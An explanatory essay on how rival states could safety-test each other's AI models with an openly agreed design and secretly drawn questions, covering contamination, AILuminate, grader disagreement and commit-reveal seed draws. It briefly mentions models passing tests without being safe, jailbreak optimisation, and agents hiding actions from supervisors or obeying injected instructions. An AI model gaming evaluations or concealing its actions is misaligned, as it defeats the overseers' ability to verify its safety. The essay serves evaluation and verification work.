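# Safety tests with a public design and secret questions: how rival states could test each other's AI models

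## The problem, and the compromise of public rules with secret questions

Developers and governments test AI models for safety by giving them prompts and tasks and judging the responses. A test might check whether a chatbot gives a nerve agent recipe to someone who asks, or whether a model that can operate a company's computers stays within the parts of the network it is allowed to use. The tester is usually the developer or an institute in the same country that the developer has some reason to trust.

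Rival states lack that trust. Suppose one state, or a company on its soil, has built a powerful model and claims that it behaves safely, for instance that it will not help anyone attack a power grid. The other state wants to check, because a dangerous model can do damage across borders. Another reason to check is that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust that others are doing the same, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, points out. The state that runs the test is the verifier, and the state or developer whose model it tests is the tested party. Under a mutual agreement, each state is the verifier for the other.

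### Probes, distributions and samples

A probe is one test item, consisting of a prompt, conversation or task and a rule for judging the response. Most tests need many probes, which people or software must produce.

In an invented example, two states agree on 40 kinds of harmful request, 25 descriptions of the person asking, 10 languages, and 30 ways of disguising the request (as fiction, as homework, as a translation job and so on). The generating procedure is a program that picks one entry at random from each list and assembles a prompt. In other tests it could be a language model with agreed instructions, or a set of instructions to human writers. The four lists allow 40 × 25 × 10 × 30 = 300,000 different probes, all equally likely. The declared distribution is the full set of possible probes, with the probability of each.

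In this toy case, a verifier could perhaps run all 300,000 probes by machine. Realistic generating procedures have far more possible outputs, and human graders are slow, so the verifier takes a random sample of, say, 1,000 probes. If the model misbehaves on 2 percent of the declared distribution, the sample will turn up about 20 failures. Like an opinion poll, this works because nobody chose the sample to get a particular result and the respondents did not rehearse their answers.

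### If every question is public

The simplest arrangement is to publish the whole test. The tested party can then check that the questions are reasonable, and third countries can rerun the test. But the verifier fears that the developer will train the model on those questions. This could happen by accident, since developers train models on much of the text on the internet, including published tests. Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early case in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved 10 out of 10 older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and 0 out of 10 recent ones. Twenty problems is a tiny sample, but a gap that wide looks like memorisation.

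This can get as bad as possible for any finite test, according to a short lemma proved in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018).

Lemma. Let X be an infinite set of inputs, and let the task T be a rule that gives each input x its correct response T(x), from a set Y with more than one element. Let the test S be a finite subset of X. Then for every probability measure μ on X, there is a model M that responds correctly to every input in S and responds wrongly to an input drawn from μ with probability 1 − μ(S).

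Proof. For each x in S, let M(x) = T(x). For each x outside S, let M(x) be some element of Y other than T(x), which exists because Y has at least two elements. Then M is right on all of S and wrong on the complement of S, which has measure 1 − μ(S).

Here μ is how often each input comes up in real use, so μ(S) is the share of real use that the test questions cover. For a practical test that share is close to zero, so the model in the proof scores 100 percent on the test while being wrong nearly all the time in real use. The proof works whenever X is bigger than S, even if X is finite. If the complete published test were 1,000 of the 300,000 probes above, a model could handle those 1,000 safely and fail on the other 299,000, which make up 99.7 percent of the declared distribution.

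No sensible developer would build exactly that model. The lemma establishes only that it exists, and Buchsbaum and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse the worst case rather than the typical one. They also give milder, real examples from the car industry. From 2008 Volkswagen equipped small diesel cars with engines that behaved differently during emissions tests and polluted more on most roads. According to some reports, Fiat diesels switched off their emission control after 22 minutes of driving, when the German test lasts 20. Buchsbaum and colleagues add that gaming a test in this way need not be malicious, because engineers can come to treat the measure as the definition of quality.

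The lemma assumes that someone chooses the test S first and then builds M to fit it. If the developer instead finishes the model before the verifier draws S at random, M cannot depend on S, and the score on the sample is a fair estimate of the score on the whole distribution. If the cheating model that memorised 1,000 published probes were given 1,000 newly drawn ones, it would on average have memorised about three of them, and it would fail the other 997 or so.

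A fresh draw also has a limit. In the toy example, the declared distribution is a finite set of 300,000 probes that anyone can write out in full from the four lists. The lemma still applies when S is that entire set, so some model behaves well on all 300,000 probes and badly on every request the lists leave out. No draw from the declared distribution can detect this. The lemma doesn't show how close a real developer could come to building such a model, which is an empirical question.

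### If everything is secret

Now suppose the verifier keeps everything secret, including the topics, questions, grading and pass mark. The developer cannot train on the questions, but it also cannot tell an honest test from a rigged one.

A verifier with access to the model could easily rig the test. It could try tens of thousands of prompts in private, pick fifty that the model failed, and present them as the test. It could also grade harshly, or set the pass mark after seeing the score. Buchsbaum and colleagues describe a commercial version, in which a buyer with free access to a model tries to bring down the price by designing a test that the model will do badly on. They also mention that such a buyer might simply copy the model.

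The tested state may also fear that the verifier will use the test to gather intelligence. Questions labeled as biosecurity could reveal what the model has learned about the state's own laboratories, and questions labeled as cybersecurity could measure how useful the model would be to the state's hackers. If the topics are secret, the state can't object to them.

Total secrecy may also hurt the verifier. If the verifier announces that the rival's model failed, the rival will call the test rigged, and other governments will have no way to tell who is right.

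Cryptography solves part of this. Buchsbaum and colleagues propose secure multi-party computation, a family of techniques that let two parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. The seller puts in the model, the buyer puts in the test, and only the result comes out. Because the buyer never handles the model, the buyer cannot tailor the test to its weaknesses. Buchsbaum and colleagues concede that the buyer can still write an unreasonably hard test, and they leave the problem of getting a "truthful" test to later work. The two sides still have to discuss and agree on whether the questions are fair.

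### Publishing the design and hiding the questions

The compromise is therefore for the parties to negotiate the rules of the test openly, while the verifier keeps the specific questions secret until the test is over. School exams have long worked this way, since pupils can read the syllabus but don't see the exam paper in advance.

Truong and colleagues argue that AI benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, should have a public design and private content. The "design" is the account of what the benchmark is meant to measure, plus the evidence that the scores do measure it. The "content" is the questions, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether a response matches the key, and the method for combining the results into one score. Stanford's HELM publishes both design and content, while Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards keep both largely private. The face recognition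 tests run by NIST, the US standards institute, come closer to the proposed split, since NIST publishes the protocols but vendors never see the images.

Truong and colleagues want to hide the content mainly to prevent contamination like that in the Codeforces case, but they also draw on economic theory for a second reason. In a 2018 model by Ederer and colleagues, an employer tells a worker that chance will decide which of two sets of weights determines the pay. The worker, not knowing which tasks will count most, spreads the effort over all of them. This can work better than the best fully transparent scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which tasks come easily. A developer facing a secret draw is in a similar position, because it has to prepare for the whole syllabus. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that openness works better in some models, when the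 people being tested respond to it by improving rather than by gaming the test.

Publishing a test's design helps outsiders decide whether to trust it. If a benchmark's makers say it measures general intelligence but it consists mostly of coding problems, outsiders can notice only if they can see how it was built. A company that sells services to the firms its benchmark ranks also has a motive to skew the results in its clients' favor. Rival states have a much stronger motive to skew a test against each other's models.

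For that reason, more of the test has to be public when the parties are states. Truong and colleagues keep the decision rule, the scoring method and the thresholds secret, although elsewhere they count "scoring criteria" as part of the design that should be transparent. An unpublished threshold might be acceptable when a company ranks chatbots, but a verifier that hid one from a rival state could decide what counts as a failure after reading the responses. The compromise between states therefore makes the grading rule and the pass mark public, along with the categories and the generating procedure, and keeps only the sampled questions secret. The disadvantage for the verifier is that the developer knows exactly what earns a pass and can train for it.

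### The steps in order

1. Agree the specification. This is the open document that fixes the categories and their weights, the generating procedure, the number of probes, the grading rule and the pass mark. Either side can refuse a category that looks like espionage.
2. Freeze the model. The tested party fixes one exact version, including the filters and standing instructions around it, and hands over a cryptographic fingerprint that would expose a later swap.
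3. Draw. The verifier uses the generating procedure to produce the secret probes, starting from random numbers that neither side could choose alone.
4. Run. The model responds to every probe, and both sides keep a record.
5. Grade. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, applies the agreed rule to each response and counts the failures.
6. Reveal. The verifier shows the tested party the probes and the grades, and the tested party checks that the probes really came from the agreed procedure.
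7. Dispute. For a fixed period the tested party can contest particular probes or grades, under rules that the specification already contains.

The specification is written before the verifier has access to the model, so that the verifier can't shape the rules around weaknesses it has already found. The model is frozen before the questions are drawn because, by the lemma, it cannot adapt to questions that did not exist when it was frozen.

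Secrecy is most fragile during the test itself. Truong and colleagues note that testing a model over the internet means sending the full text of every question to the developer's machines, where the developer can store it, so a question is secret only until it is asked. The verifier can send all the questions in one short session, so that the developer has no time to react, or the two sides can run the model on computers that both of them guard. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers still have to build small computing clusters that two parties could physically secure together.

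Revealing the questions also makes them unusable for later tests, so the next test needs new ones. Buchsbaum and colleagues warn that fresh random tests are expensive when people have to create and label each case, as with street scenes for a self-driving car. They propose that the tester never reveal the questions and add some random noise before announcing "pass" or "fail". The same n questions can then test a number of models that grows roughly with n². That suits a regulator that everybody trusts, but rivals need the reveal because it is the tested party's only good way of catching a rigged draw.

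A state may also refuse to cooperate, for example by declining to freeze a model or disputing every grade. Baker and colleagues suggest treating such refusals as presumptive evidence of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or writing the agreement so that refusal is itself a breach.

### How far states have come

Plans for AI agreements already include model tests. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs: checking that the large-scale computing a state declares follows the rules, and checking that the state is not running anything it has not declared. Testing belongs to the first job. One rule they imagine would require tests of how much every future frontier model widens access to weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, the developer might have to reduce it, and demonstrate the reduction in further tests, before deploying the model on a large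 scale.

Passing the test would prove little by itself in such a scheme, because the tested state could submit a safe model and run a different one in a secret data centre. The second job exists to address this, but much of the equipment for it has not been built or tested. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the methods based on chips and sensors until much more research is done, while whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation. They do not address whether a given score on a given test makes anyone safer, which they treat as a separate problem.

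Diplomacy between the United States and China is well behind the plans. In May 2026 Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). In September the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

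The closest the two sides have come to the subject of testing was on 10 November, in prepared remarks by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging practices is much less than letting a rival test your models, but a shared specification would probably have to begin there.

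After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Press reports up to 4 December 2026 mention no separate session of the dialogue, and none describes the United States and China testing each other's models or agreeing to do so.

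It may be a while before they do. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In the same report, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that even the incident channel requires each government to first make its own AI companies report serious incidents. A testing agreement would face a similar problem, because many of the models belong to private companies, and a government can only promise to freeze a model if it has the power to make the company do it.

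## What the parties agree in the open

A specification agreed by two states has to cover the categories, weights, generating procedure, grading rule, number of probes and pass mark, as well as the languages and formats of the probes and a date for revising it. The verifier will later decide anything the states leave vague, when it is testing the rival's model and has a motive to decide harshly.

In an invented example, the test has six categories, and each state will run it on the other's model. The model should not help anyone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into the computers of a power grid or hospital, or impersonate officials to commit fraud. When the model operates a computer itself, it should not use access it wasn't given, obey harmful instructions hidden in a document it is reading, or conceal its actions from the people supervising it. Each category counts for one sixth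 of the score. The verifier draws 200 secret probes for each category, or 1,200 in all.

The closest existing precedent for such a test is AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots run by MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of technology companies and researchers. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 12 hazard categories and two sets of 12,000 English prompts, one for practice and one that stays hidden. MLCommons has faced only a mild version of the problem, because the companies whose chatbots it grades are competitors and not hostile powers, but it had to make nearly all the same choices.

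### Categories and weights

Graders need more than a category name to judge responses consistently. If the specification lists only "cyberattacks", one grader could pass a model that explains how a famous computer virus worked, while another could fail it. Ghosh and colleagues therefore define each hazard by what a response may and may not contain. A response may describe violent crimes, for example, but may not enable, encourage or endorse them.

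Even careful definitions leave some cases out. AILuminate's defamation rule treats damaging falsehoods about living people as unacceptable and those about people dead for at least 25 years as acceptable, but it doesn't cover someone who died ten years ago. Companies could settle that with an email, but rival states could argue about it for weeks if passing the test depended on it.

The United States and China would also start from different lists of risks. China's first list was in the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the document names more than 30 specific risks, including algorithmic bias, disclosure of personal information and copyright infringement. Version 1.0 of AILuminate has categories for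 privacy and intellectual property but none for bias.

The Chinese authorities then used that document as the basis for a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The Chinese word *anquan* in the title can mean either safety or security, as CSET notes. The standard's own English title uses "security", while CSET's translation uses "safety". Two governments could sign a text containing that word and, in good faith, understand it differently.

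The weights can matter as much as the list of categories. Suppose a model fails 12 percent of the weapons probes in the six-category test and no other probes. Its overall failure rate is 2 percent if the categories have equal weight, 6 percent if weapons counts for half the score, and 0.6 percent if it counts for a twentieth. A verifier that could choose the weights after seeing the responses could therefore raise or lower the overall rate to suit its interests.

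AILuminate has 1,000 hidden prompts in each category and computes its overall score from all of them, so every category has equal weight. This is simple, but it means that giving medical advice without a disclaimer lowers a model's score as much as helping someone make nerve gas. MLCommons partly compensates by also grading each hazard separately. States could go further and require a pass in every category. They would then need a rule for responses that cross categories, such as help with a crime in response to a prompt about defamation. AILuminate counts a response under its prompt's category, which in this case is defamation.

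### Languages, formats and settings

If the specification does not set the language of the questions, the verifier could ask them all in a language the model handles badly, and the tested state could insist on the language its developer used for most of the safety training.

Translating the probes doesn't fully solve this. The team behind AILuminate wrote its prompts and grading guidelines in American English and to fit US cultural norms, which Ghosh and colleagues list as a limitation. For later versions in French, Hindi and Simplified Chinese, suppliers could use machine translation with human revision. MLCommons recognised the limits of this approach in Hindi, and of the suppliers' lay understanding of Indian culture, so it commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 1,000 Hindi prompts in each of two categories, hate and sex-related crimes, with help from social workers,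 journalists and psychologists. A translated probe may be easier or harder than the original, so two states that want "the same test" in two languages have to define what that means.

A test's format includes the number of messages, the tools the model can use, and how hard the simulated user tries. In the AILuminate benchmark, every test consists of one prompt and one response. Half of the design covers naive users who simply ask for something harmful, and the other half covers slightly more knowledgeable users who add an excuse, such as being a safety researcher. The benchmark leaves out expert attackers who adapt to each refusal, and Ghosh and colleagues expect them to get substantially more unsafe responses. They also report a preliminary study by PRISM Eval, a French company, in which the effectiveness of prompts rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps of optimisation. If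 the parties specified only "disguised requests", the test could therefore be fairly easy or extremely hard.

The model's settings also affect the result. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to record how much randomness they allow in the model's output, how much reasoning they let it do, and whether its safeguards are on. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, but not China. The guide mostly covers measuring what models can do. It excludes testing whether a model refuses harmful requests, testing how it tends to behave, and building new tests, so two rival states would have to work out much of what they need for themselves.

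### How much of the generating procedure to publish

For AILuminate, MLCommons hired three suppliers to write roughly equal numbers of prompts, spread evenly over the hazards and the two types of user. The prompts had to be new, but suppliers could write variants of a new prompt if they were not essentially the same. Suppliers also had to record whether a language model had generated or translated any part of a prompt. A later MLCommons announcement describes all 24,000 prompts as "human-authored". The two accounts may be compatible, but a rival state would want to know for certain whether they are.

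If a language model writes the probes, someone has to choose which one, and other models from the same developer might find its probes unusually easy. In an appendix on how benchmarks go wrong, Ghosh and colleagues suggest comparing systems that may have this advantage with the others, and dropping the machine-written prompts if the advantage proves unfair.

The parties also have to decide how much of the procedure to disclose. There are three levels:

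- Names-only disclosure: the developer learns the names of the categories and nothing more about the questions.
- Practice-set disclosure: the developer also gets the instructions that the question writers follow, and a practice set of probes from the declared distribution.
- Full-program disclosure: the developer gets the complete generating program and can produce as many probes as it likes, of exactly the kind that the verifier will draw.

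Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards are close to names-only disclosure, since Truong and colleagues report that the broad task categories are public and the specifics are hidden. If rival states disclosed this little, a tested state that objected to a probe as unfair after the test would have no description of a fair one to compare it with.

Anyone can download 1,200 of AILuminate's practice prompts, and developers can ask for the rest. MLCommons drew the practice and hidden sets at random from the same pool, so it describes them as "designed to be statistically equivalent". If a verifier picked the practice set by hand, it could publish the easy prompts and keep the hard ones secret.

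The parties could check for this by running a model trained on neither set. If the model fails 2 percent of the time, it should fail about 240 of the 12,000 prompts in each set. If the prompts are independent of each other, chance alone would rarely make the two counts differ by more than about 45.

Full-program disclosure is possible only when a program writes the probes, because nobody can publish a human writer's thought process. It would be possible for the toy test in which a program combines entries from four lists. The tested state could inspect the whole range of possible questions before signing, but it could also train its model on as many of them as it wanted.

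NIST's face recognition tests, which use published protocols and secret images, fall somewhere between these levels. Truong and colleagues rate the design as only moderately open, because outsiders see little of the specific tasks. Companies accept this because NIST is a government agency with a reputation for neutrality. A rival state has no such reputation, so it would have to disclose more than NIST does.

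### The grading rule and the people who apply it

AILuminate's grading guidelines are public and address many hard cases in advance. A character in a story may urge an accomplice to rob a bank, but the chatbot may not urge the user to rob one. A response may include common knowledge if the user shows no malicious intent, but it may not combine available information into a plan for a crime. Graders are to assume benign intent when a case is ambiguous. Without such a rule, a verifier could decide every ambiguous case against the rival's model.

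The grader itself is secret. It is an ensemble of language models that judge each response together, and MLCommons does not reveal which models they are, what data it trained them on, or how it combines their judgments. Developers who had the grader could install it as a filter that blocks every response it would mark as a failure. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the system could then get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

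A rival state could not trust a secret grader, because the verifier might have tuned it to be harsh. In one compromise, the verifier would commit to the grader before the test by publishing a fingerprint of it, like the one that fixes the model. People from both states would regrade a sample of the responses after the test.

Even an honest grader makes mistakes, and these are the largest source of error that Ghosh and colleagues have observed in AILuminate. They designed the grader to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. AILuminate can tolerate this because it grades most systems relative to reference models, whose scores have the same bias. If two states agreed on a fixed failure rate as the pass mark, nothing would offset that bias.

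The International Network recommends checking automated graders against human judgments on a representative sample of responses. Rivals would then have to decide whose humans to use. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, calculate what happens when the two sides' graders don't fully agree. In their setting, a model's owner grades many responses and an auditor rechecks a few with its own grader. Each grade is a number between 0 and 1, where 1 can stand for a failure. The graders may disagree completely on a fraction ρ of the cases and by at most γ on the rest. Their average disagreement is then at most

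κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ.

The two average grades cannot differ by more than κ either. Let g be the gap between the highest failure rate that should pass and the lowest that should fail. A model at the top of the passing range may look worse by κ to the other side's graders, and a model at the bottom of the failing range may look better by κ. The gap that remains is

(lowest failing rate − κ) − (highest passing rate + κ) = g − 2κ.

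Suppose the two states in the six-category test want a model to pass if it misbehaves on at most 1 percent of the declared distribution, and to fail if it misbehaves on at least 5 percent. Then g is 4 percentage points. Every response is either a failure or not, so γ is zero when the graders agree. If they disagree on 1 response in 100, κ is 1 point. The verifier's graders may then find a rate of 2 percent for a model that the tested side's graders put at 1 percent, and 4 percent for a model they put at 5 percent. That leaves a usable gap of 2 points.

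If the graders disagree on 2 responses in 100, both models may appear to fail 3 percent of the time, and adding more probes would not reveal the gap between them. Failures are so rare that disagreements can outnumber them even when graders agree 98 percent of the time. In 1,200 responses, the graders would disagree on 24, twice the 12 failures expected from a model that misbehaves 1 percent of the time.

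A narrower gap also requires more grading. In the protocol that Couteau and colleagues analyse, the number of responses each side has to grade grows with 1/(g − 2κ)² for a given g. Cutting the usable gap from 4 points to 2 therefore requires about four times as many graded responses.

Couteau and colleagues assume the limit on disagreement without checking it. They also assume that both sides fix their grading before the exchange begins, so neither can change a grade in response to the other's questions. Rivals can't take either assumption for granted. They could estimate κ in advance by having both sides grade the same responses to the practice set, but graders who were lenient in the trial might become strict once they knew that the responses came from the rival's model. Mixing in unlabelled responses from other models would make it harder for graders to single out the rival's.

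MLCommons warns against reducing disagreement by removing every probe that graders argue about, because these probes often test the most important boundaries. It cites a 2026 analysis by Messing, who found that disagreement between evaluators over particular items accounted for 44 to 61 percent of the variance in safety measurements. MLCommons plans to send such probes to qualified human reviewers, and states could have a mixed panel review them.

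### Number of probes, pass mark and revision

The specification should fix the number of probes, because otherwise the verifier can keep asking until it has enough failures. The International Network recommends choosing the number by power analysis, which calculates how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. The parties should also fix how many times to run each probe, since a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

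A large number of probes can overstate how much a test covers. The appendix by Ghosh and colleagues describes "bulking", in which test makers multiply a few original prompts by applying a list of tactics or making small changes in wording. If the 1,200 probes consisted of 60 basic requests with 20 variants each, a single blind spot could make a model fail 20 times, while the test could easily miss another blind spot entirely. The appendix suggests reporting the number of original prompts and templates as well as the total.

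AILuminate's pass mark changes with the scores of other models. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. A system with at most half the reference's failure rate gets "Very Good", and one with at least three times the reference's rate gets "Poor". If the reference fails 2 percent of the time, a system that fails 1 percent of the time is "Very Good", but if the reference improves to 0.5 percent, the same system drops to "Fair" without having changed. This is a reasonable way to push an industry forward, but under an agreement between states, a model could lose its pass because a third company released a better one.

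States would need a fixed threshold, and AILuminate has one only for its top grade, "Excellent". That grade requires a failure rate of at most about 0.1 percent, or 12 of the 12,000 hidden prompts. Ghosh and colleagues report that none of the systems tested at the time came close.

The Chinese pass marks look far more lenient than AILuminate's, though the two aren't directly comparable because the questions and the definition of a bad response are different. According to a summary by the vendor Tech Jack Solutions, a service meets the 2025 standard if at least 90 percent of its responses to 1,000 test questions are acceptable, which allows 100 bad ones. The questions have to cover 31 categories of risk. In a separate test of 300 questions that the service should refuse, it has to refuse at least 95 percent, so it may answer 15. Because a percentage means little without the procedure and the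 grading rule behind it, negotiators would have to settle all three together.

According to the same summary, those 300 questions come from a bank that must hold at least 500. Rivals would need a much bigger bank. If the verifier revealed its questions after every test, the developer would have seen 60 percent of a 500-question bank after one test and, on average, 84 percent after two.

Any test also becomes less useful over time. In April 2026, MLCommons announced that it would replace AILuminate's prompts from a reserve when measurements show that they have stopped working, for example because nearly every system passes them. After each change, it plans to recompute the balance between categories and the spread of difficulty. MLCommons also reports that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmarks, against a median of 5 across 26 benchmarks.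 MLCommons is reporting on its own product, although it describes BenchRisk as independent. It still expects AILuminate to degrade over time.

Rival states could copy the reserve of unused questions, but they should be wary of retiring the questions that every model passes. This makes the test harder, so a fixed pass mark becomes stricter without anyone agreeing to it. The verifier, which holds the secret questions, would also decide which to retire. It would be safer to draw new questions from the same declared distribution each time, and to require both states to sign any change to that distribution.

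The International Network recommends version numbers that distinguish major changes in design from small additions and bug fixes. Under Couteau and colleagues' stricter framework, a certificate covers only the exact generator, model and grading rule used in the audit, and a change to any of them requires a new certificate. A fixed revision date matters because a state whose models pass an outdated test would otherwise have a strong reason to keep that test.

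### Bargaining over the list

Each state comes to the negotiations knowing more about its own models than the other side does. Suppose one state's developers find that their model fails 12 percent of the probes about breaking into power grids and hospitals and none in the other five categories, for an overall failure rate of 2 percent. If the state's negotiators get that category removed, the rate falls to zero. They don't have to admit the reason, because they can object that the category amounts to espionage, and that may even be true. They could also keep the category but define it narrowly enough to exclude the requests the model fails.

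Anyone could join the working group that developed AILuminate's hazard categories, and the group made its design decisions by consensus. Employees of Google and Meta, two of the companies whose models MLCommons chose for its first results, co-wrote the paper with Ghosh. The paper does not describe anyone negotiating to have a hazard left out, but consensus gives participants some power to block decisions, and a state with a weakness to hide would use that power.

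One remedy is to agree on the specification before the models exist. Negotiators who don't know where their next model will be weak have less reason to ask for exceptions. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, fixing its design before they collect data. The International Network considers preregistration best practice for AI tests too, with the plan approved before evaluators start setting up the model.

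Early agreement would help only partly. New models often share training data and methods with old ones, so a developer can guess where the next one will have problems. A state may also know in advance which abilities it wants to keep. If its military wants a model that is good at cyberattacks, its negotiators will resist tests for that ability. The parties will also have to revise an early specification to cover risks nobody foresaw, and by then they will know their models' weaknesses. They could apply each revision only to models whose training starts after they sign it, but then the newest risks would go untested for a while.

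The other remedy is to let each side add categories that the other cannot veto. In the six-category test, the states might agree on four and add one each. Neither state could then use the negotiations to keep out a category in which its rival suspects a weakness.

A state could abuse the right to add categories. It might propose one about the rival's weapons research and call it safety, or demand answers that the rival's law forbids. Running each added category on both states' models would discourage some of this, but a state could still choose a category it had already prepared its own model for. A better safeguard is to require that every added category describe harmful behaviour and that refusing always count as a pass. A state worried about its secrets can then train its model to refuse, which the test is also meant to encourage.

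Added categories would need their own definitions, writing instructions and practice probes, as the others have, early enough for developers to prepare. Each should also have its own pass mark. Otherwise a state could lower the failure rate in the example from 2 percent to 1.7 percent by adding a seventh category that every model passes.

Letting each state add test categories that the other cannot veto looks like the stronger remedy, because it still works when both sides know their own models well. But if a state keeps its model's weakness secret, its rival may never think to add the right category. This is one argument for leaving part of the test undeclared.

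## Drawing the secret questions and proving they follow the agreed procedure

Once both states have signed the specification, someone has to pick the probes in a way that the tested party can't predict and the verifier can't control.

When a program generates the probes, all its random choices come from one number, the seed. Anyone with the program and the seed can reproduce the probes. In the toy test with four lists, the program could combine the seed with the number 1 to pick the first probe, with the number 2 to pick the second, and so on.

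If the two states write the seed into the specification, the developer can immediately run the program and read all 1,000 questions, so they are no longer secret.

If the verifier picks the seed alone and in secret, it can't write an unfair question, because the agreed program generates every probe, but it can try seeds until it finds one that produces unusually many failures. If a model fails on 2 percent of the declared distribution, a fair draw of 1,000 probes produces about 20 failures. A verifier with access to the model, or to a public version that behaves much like it, could run all 300,000 possible probes once and then work out the score for any seed without running the model again. The worst of 10,000 seeds would typically produce about 39 failures, and the verifier could still truthfully show that every probe came from the agreed program.

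### A draw that neither side controls

The remedy is to make the seed from two numbers, one from each side. This relies on a hash function, which turns any text or file into a short fingerprint. Anyone can compute the fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from it or to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Here, H is the hash function and S is the text of the specification.

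1. The verifier picks a long random number v, keeps it secret and publishes H(v). This is a commitment, because the verifier can no longer switch to another number without the mismatch showing.
2. The tested party freezes the model and publishes F, a hash of its weights (the numbers that training produced) and of the filters, instructions and settings around it.
3. The tested party picks its own random number t and publishes it.
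4. The verifier computes the seed, H(S, F, v, t), runs the generating program and puts the probes to the model.
5. After the test, the verifier publishes v. The tested party checks that v matches the commitment, computes the seed and reruns the program. If any probe differs from the program's output, the verifier has cheated.

Each side has to trust only its own number. The verifier commits to v before it sees t, so it can't steer the seed if t is random. The tested party can't predict the seed, whatever t it picks, as long as v is random and secret. But v has to be long. If it were between one and a million, the tested party could hash every candidate and find the one that matched the commitment.

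Changing the order of these steps would let one side bias the draw. If the tested party published t before the verifier committed to v, the verifier could try values of v until it found a hard set of probes. If the verifier published v first, the tested party could try values of t until it found an easy set. The model must also be frozen before t is published, because the verifier can then compute the questions, and a spy in its offices could send them to a developer who was still training.

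The method goes back to Blum's *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981). Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and need to decide who gets the car. Bob doesn't want to call heads and then have to take Alice's word that he lost. In the simplest version, Alice picks a whole number x and sends Bob a scrambled form of it. Bob guesses whether x is odd or even, and Alice then sends him x so that he can check.

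Blum worried that the scrambled number might reveal whether x was odd or even. In his full version, Bob multiplies two large primes to get a number n, and Alice sends the remainder of x² after division by n. Several values of x give the same remainder, half of one mathematical type and half of another, so Bob can only guess which type Alice started from. Alice could cheat by finding a value of the opposite type, but that would amount to factoring n, which Blum assumed she couldn't do.

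Blum intended the method for any case where one of two adversaries, Alice, must use a random number and hide it from the other until later, but would rather choose the number herself. The verifier in a safety test is in Alice's position.

### If the verifier cancels

The verifier sees the probes first. If they look easy, it might falsely claim that its computers have broken down and ask for a new draw. Suppose a sound model has a 5 percent chance of failing a fair draw, and the verifier can guess the result from a public version of the model. With five draws to choose from, the chance that the model would fail at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

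Blum noticed the same weakness, that Alice might dislike the result and claim Bob never sent his guess, so he added a judge who forces both to finish. Rival states have no such judge. More rounds of messages can reduce the advantage of quitting but can't remove it, because one side always learns something first.

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, calculate how much repeated draws help a cheat. In their example, someone holds 1,000 private items, ten of them faulty, and has to show auditors a random 100. An honest draw misses all ten faulty items with probability 0.35. If the holder can secretly make five draws and show only the best one, the probability rises to 0.88.

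The NoCherry protocol gives each draw a name in advance and registers it with several independent servers. An honest server refuses a second draw under the same name, and the auditors ask the servers directly which draws they have registered. In one of the experiments, only 39 of 70 draws reached all three servers in time, so a cheat could plausibly have blamed the network for a missing registration. With a better way of setting the clock, 126 of 140 did. An audit under NoCherry still fails if one required registration is missing, even when the cause is a genuine fault.

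States could number their tests in the same way and allow one draw per number. A verifier that cancels after receiving t would forfeit, and the model would count as having passed. But this would give the tested state a reason to sabotage the verifier's computers. A milder rule would require the verifier to publish v immediately after a breakdown and let the two sides finish the test later with the same probes. The tested state would have read the probes by then, but a frozen model can't learn from them. The verifier would forfeit only if it refused to publish v. Under this rule, the test would depend heavily on the fingerprint to detect a substitute model, since the developer would have both the probes and time to prepare one.

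### Public sources of randomness

The numbers v and t protect the two states only from each other. If both governments wanted an easy test, perhaps to reassure their neighbours, they could agree on v and t beforehand and stage the draw.

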